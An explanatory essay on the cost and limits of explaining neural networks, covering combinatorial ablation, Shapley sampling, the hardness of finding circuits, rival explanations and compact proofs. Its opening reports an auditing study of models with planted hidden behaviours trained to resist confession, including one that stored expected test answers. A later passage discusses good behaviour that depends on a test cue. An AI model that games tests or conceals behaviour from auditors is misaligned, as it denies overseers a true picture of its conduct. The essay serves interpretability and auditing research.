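Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did not beat the best tools that only questioned it. On the models easiest to audit, five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

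Steering towards honesty did harm partly because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator spent its time on those. In other cases, the investigator failed to use the right evidence after a tool found it. For example, one model had learned to write programs that simply stored the expected test answers. A tool revealed internal features related to programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour.

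These rates probably understate what is now possible, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than today's best. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. The scoring was also generous, since it did not penalize wrong guesses. In a real audit, an auditor would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right.

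## How much does a full explanation cost?

Checking ten guesses is manageable, but the number of tests grows quickly when parts may matter in combination. Thompson's tone discriminator is a convenient example for an estimate because it had 100 cells and each evaluation took five seconds.

| Parts removed at once | Tests | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 8 minutes |
| Two | 4,950 | 7 hours |
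| Three | 161,700 | 9 days |
| Four | 3,921,225 | 7½ months |
| Every possible combination | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 2 × 10²³ years |

Faster equipment helps only with the upper rows. With a thousand copies of the system running in parallel, an experimenter could test all the triples in under 14 minutes. But each extra part doubles the number of combinations, so a thousandfold speed-up makes it possible to test every combination of only about ten more parts in the same time. Without the speed-up, testing every combination of just the 32 cells that turned out to matter would have taken Thompson about 680 years.

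The times in the table are also too low. An experimenter can clamp each cell at 0 or 1, so each pair needs four tests, which raises the time for all pairs from 7 hours to 27. Noisy scores also require repeated runs. If the score has a standard deviation of 10 points from run to run, reducing the standard error to half a point takes 400 runs of each damaged version. Even with only one test per cell or pair, the single removals would then take more than two days and the pairs almost four months.

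### What sampling saves and what it misses

Sampling makes Shapley values practical to estimate. For 100 parts, 1,000 random orders require about 99,000 tests, which take just under six days. If a part's contribution always lies between 0 and 100 points, the standard error of its estimated value is at most 1.6 points, however many parts the system has. Halving the error takes four times as many orders.

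Random orders are good at revealing backup pairs, because the unit that joins first gets the credit, and each unit joins first in about half of the orders. Removing randomly chosen pairs from the intact system is much less effective. If the system contains one backup pair, a sample of 500 pairs has a 90% chance of missing it.

However, random orders can miss a part that matters only in a rare combination. Suppose unit A is useless unless five particular parts are working and five others are not. Only one random order in 2,772 adds A under those conditions, so 1,000 orders have a 70% chance of showing no effect. A's true Shapley value is about 0.04 points, so even a perfect estimate would make A look useless. But if the second five parts share a fuse, they may all fail together, and the system will then depend entirely on A.

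Thompson's program also saved time by leaving every harmless clamp in place while it tried the next one. One pass over 100 cells takes little more than eight minutes and ends with a set of cells that can perform the task. That set may not be the smallest one that can, or the only one.

### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how quickly the work of finding such sets grows with network size. They considered multi-layer perceptrons, which pass signals through successive layers of simple units. They asked, among other things, whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, matches the whole network's output on a particular input.

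This problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Such a method would also yield fast methods for tens of thousands of other problems that now have none.

One of those problems is finding a clique, a group of people who are all friends with one another. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of searching Facebook for a clique of 300. The hardness proof shows how to turn any search of this kind into a search for a network circuit:

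1. Build a network with one input neuron and connect it to one neuron for each person. When the input is on, all of these are active.
2. Add one neuron for each friendship, which is active only if the neurons for both friends are active.
3. Add an output neuron that is active only if at least 44,850 friendship neurons are active. This is the number of pairs among 300 people.
4. Look for a circuit of at most 45,152 neurons that keeps the output on.

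A circuit within the limit has room for the input, the output, 300 people and 44,850 friendships. Three hundred people can have 44,850 friendships among themselves only if they are all friends, so the people in such a circuit form a clique. The network has only four layers, so shallow networks are not necessarily easier to explain.

Adolfi and colleagues found that it is also hard to identify a small set of neurons whose ablation or clamping changes the output, or a small set to patch. Fast methods cannot guarantee a set close to the smallest size. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input, instead of just one, belongs to a class of problems that is probably harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test dataset can fail elsewhere.

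Some more modest questions are easy to answer. For example, finding a "quasi-minimal" circuit among 100 parts takes at most seven tests, or 35 seconds. Such a circuit produces the behaviour and contains at least one part known to be indispensable, though it may contain many superfluous ones. The experimenter lists the parts in any order and removes the first 50, then removes 25 more if the behaviour survives or restores 25 if it doesn't. Continuing to halve the step leads to a circuit that works and a part whose removal breaks it.

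ACDC, the automatic method that intervenes on connections, goes through components one at a time and drops each one whose removal makes little difference. Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones. The same is true of Thompson's program, which worked similarly.

Checking for backups is also practical when the experimenter suspects only a few parts. Testing all 1,024 combinations of ten parts takes 85 minutes, however large the rest of the system is.

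### What the hardness results assume

Exact Shapley values are hard to obtain. A researcher who can only run experiments must test every combination of parts, because each combination has some weight in the Shapley formula and any untested one could change the answer. With a complete description of the network, the researcher might be able to calculate the values instead, but in general that calculation is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula.

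| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No polynomial-time method always finds the smallest sufficient circuit | P ≠ NP |
| Keeping the network shallow or the circuit small does not remove the difficulty | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| No polynomial-time method calculates exact Shapley values for every known network | Counting solutions takes more than polynomial time, which follows from P ≠ NP |
| Exact Shapley values need every combination if only experiments are possible | None |

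P ≠ NP is the unproved claim that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Fortnow firmly believes it but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime.

The second assumption is about whether a problem becomes manageable when some quantity stays small. For cliques, the assumption is that no algorithm finds k mutual friends among n people in time f(k) × nᶜ, where c is a constant and f can grow arbitrarily fast. Until recently, the Exponential Time Hypothesis was an important reason to believe this. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with n variables can be true, needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero.

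In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions, so it is relevant to the counting problem behind Shapley values. But its running time is still far from polynomial, and the results that rest on P ≠ NP are unaffected. The refutation removes one argument for FPT ≠ W[1] but doesn't disprove that statement, because statements derived from a false hypothesis can still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out.

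### Hard problems with easy cases

These are all worst-case results. They show that no fast method works for every network, but one may still work for the networks people actually train. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that solve the problems we care about perfectly well. According to Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), methods for NP-complete problems have improved so much that people rarely meet an instance they can't solve unless they go looking for one.

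Some programs solve satisfiability problems like 3-SAT well in practice, and they could help researchers find small circuits. For a single input, researchers can translate the search into a satisfiability problem and give it to one of these programs.

Theoretical speed can be equally misleading. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's new algorithm stops trying every possibility and begins to save work only for formulas with at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

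Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods for finding circuits often disagree and return circuits that are unfaithful or needlessly large. This is reasonable evidence that current methods are not finding the smallest circuits, but weaker evidence that the networks are hard cases, since a poor search method can fail on an easy problem.

### Two correct explanations of one network

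Even unlimited computing time would not always produce a single explanation. Suppose a small network has to signal when exactly one of two lamps is on. It has four internal units, P, Q, R and S, and its output is on if P − Q + R + S is at least 1.

| Lamps on | P: at least one | Q: both | R: only the left | S: only the right | P − Q | R + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
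| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One researcher removes R and S, finds that the network still works, and concludes that it checks for "at least one but not both". Another removes P and Q and concludes that it checks for "only the left or only the right". The two remaining circuits both give the right answer on every input, yet they share no internal units.

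More lesions would show that neither explanation is complete. Removing Q alone makes the network signal when both lamps are on, which the second researcher's explanation cannot account for. The intact network contains both mechanisms, so the question of which one is *the* mechanism has no correct answer.

In real networks, it is much harder to tell whether rival circuits exist. Méloux and colleagues obtained many circuits for one GPT-2 task by varying the search, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) points out that adding or removing a few examples can substantially change the circuit. Adolfi and colleagues show that counting the sufficient circuits is intractable in general, so a researcher who has found three usually can't tell how many others exist.

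This matters only when the rival explanations lead to different decisions. Either explanation is enough for someone who wants to know whether the network will respond correctly to the lamps, but anyone who wants to delete unit Q to save power needs to know about both.

### How understanding shortens a proof

One way to measure the value of an explanation is by how much work it saves in proving something about the system. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

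There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove how accurate a model is by trying them all. Adding a fifth number to the input would require about 80 times as much computation. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models produce their answers. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copies the number with the most weight. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and setting the main order-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero left accuracy essentially unchanged.

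They used this knowledge to write proofs that check fewer cases. Suppose the input is 10, 25, 60, 40. The proof tests simpler inputs instead of this one. These have the same largest number and the same last number, but their other places contain only 10s and 60s, or only 25s and 60s. Because of the way attention averages its inputs, a model that is right on all of these simpler inputs must also be right on the original.

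The shortest proofs use more of the explanation. They treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and replace some calculations with simpler approximations. Wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to cover the worst case. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that uses the most harmful replacement, the opposite of Li and Janson's best constant.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
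|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the fuller explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a refinement | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times less arithmetic than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The third needs 16 times less arithmetic than the second, but its guarantee is another 25 points weaker. The models are equally accurate in every row.

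The refinement in the last two rows reduces the error from adding worst cases that cannot occur together. Suppose one part of a model contributes −3 when the last number is even and +1 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always −2, but a proof that takes each part's worst case separately has to allow for −6. Grouping everything that depends on the shared number before finding the worst case closes much of this gap, and here it doubled the guarantee for about the same effort.

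Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, explanations that match the model more closely give stronger guarantees. The guarantee is therefore a useful test of an explanation, because vague statements about what a part does will not support a short proof.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. If each of 100 parts can be off by one point in either direction, independent errors typically add up to about 10 points, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can show that the errors aren't all in the same direction. Even in the tiny transformers, the guarantee became worthless when Gross and colleagues simplified several stages of the attention calculation separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

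### From human hours to AI agents

In 2025, most of the cost of explaining a language model was skilled labour. In Anthropic's circuit-tracing work that year, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuit behind a single prompt of a few dozen words, and the researchers got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At three hours per attempt, each success takes an average of 12 hours of work. Trying 1,000 prompts would take one person about a year and a half and leave around 750 unexplained.

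Since then, AI agents have taken over parts of this work. In UNMASK, language models propose the patterns and help test them. In AuditBench, an agent conducts the whole investigation, though it had mixed success and used a much weaker model than the best of late 2026.

Progress in mathematics suggests that writing proofs about networks could become much less work. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls thinking in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves. An internal Claude model discovered Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm, and the result has a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

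The site that hosts the 3-SAT paper lists human understanding of it as "some parts". A computer can therefore confirm a result that people only partly understand, and the same could happen with proofs about neural networks. That might satisfy an engineer who needs a guarantee, but a researcher who wants to know how the network works would still need someone to simplify the proof, as Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali did for the 3-SAT result within days.

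Automation reduces the labour but doesn't remove the other obstacles. An agent that proposes explanations a thousand times faster than a person still has to test them, and it can't test 2¹⁰⁰ combinations either. A shortage of labour also wasn't the main reason Gross and colleagues' guarantees were weak. A better prover may find structure that they missed, but no short proof exists if the errors have no short explanation.

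### When to stop

Most analyses end before the explanation is complete. A sensible time to stop is when no result that the experimenter could still plausibly obtain would change the decision. The comparison is roughly:

continue if (chance of changing the decision) × (loss avoided by changing it) > cost of the further analysis

If another month of work costs $10,000 and has a 1% chance of revealing a fault, it is worthwhile only if finding the fault would save more than $1 million. These numbers are usually guesses, but writing them down prevents researchers from continuing an analysis merely because something remains unexplained.

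The decision also determines which experiment to run. Thompson and Layzell could judge the tone discriminator's long-term stability without finding out how it timed a pulse. Their analysis isn't enough to show whether the circuit will work on a different chip, and the quickest way to find out is to try it on several.

A researcher can test whether a language model's good behaviour depends on a known test cue by comparing its behaviour with and without the cue. Tracing the cue's path through the network becomes useful if the researcher wants to remove the dependency or suspects other cues that nobody has listed. Adolfi and colleagues similarly recommend designing questions around the intended use, because a modest question may be tractable when the general one is not.

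### The case for going further

The strongest reason to want a full explanation is to rule out rare but serious failures, which ordinary testing does inefficiently. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Reaching the same confidence for one failure in a million takes about three million trials, or 174 days at five seconds each. The trials must also resemble real use. If a particular phrase triggers the failure, trials without that phrase will not reveal it, however many are run.

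A partial explanation has the same weakness. Suppose a circuit reproduces a model's decisions on 99.9% of inputs. The remaining 0.1% is negligible for most purposes, but it could contain every instance of a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses. Such a failure would barely change average measures of faithfulness. Gross and colleagues therefore want proofs that cover a specific model's behaviour on all its inputs, especially as developers apply AI to more kinds of work.

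This is a good argument for wanting such proofs, but the existing ones are too weak. Even a proof that a model picks the largest of four numbers at least 95.31% of the time allows almost 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million possible inputs. Testing every input gives that model's exact accuracy, but a language model has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

Proving one narrow property of a system may be more realistic than explaining everything about it. For a robot that works near people, that property might be a maximum speed, which an engineer can guarantee with a separate limiter on the motors, without understanding the controller. But many serious failures of language models, such as helping someone carry out an attack, have no equally simple definition that a limiter could enforce.

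Running out of money or time is not a reason to approve a system if the analysis can't rule out a grave failure and no limiter can prevent it. The people responsible can stop the analysis and still refuse to use the system, or use it only where the failure would do little harm.
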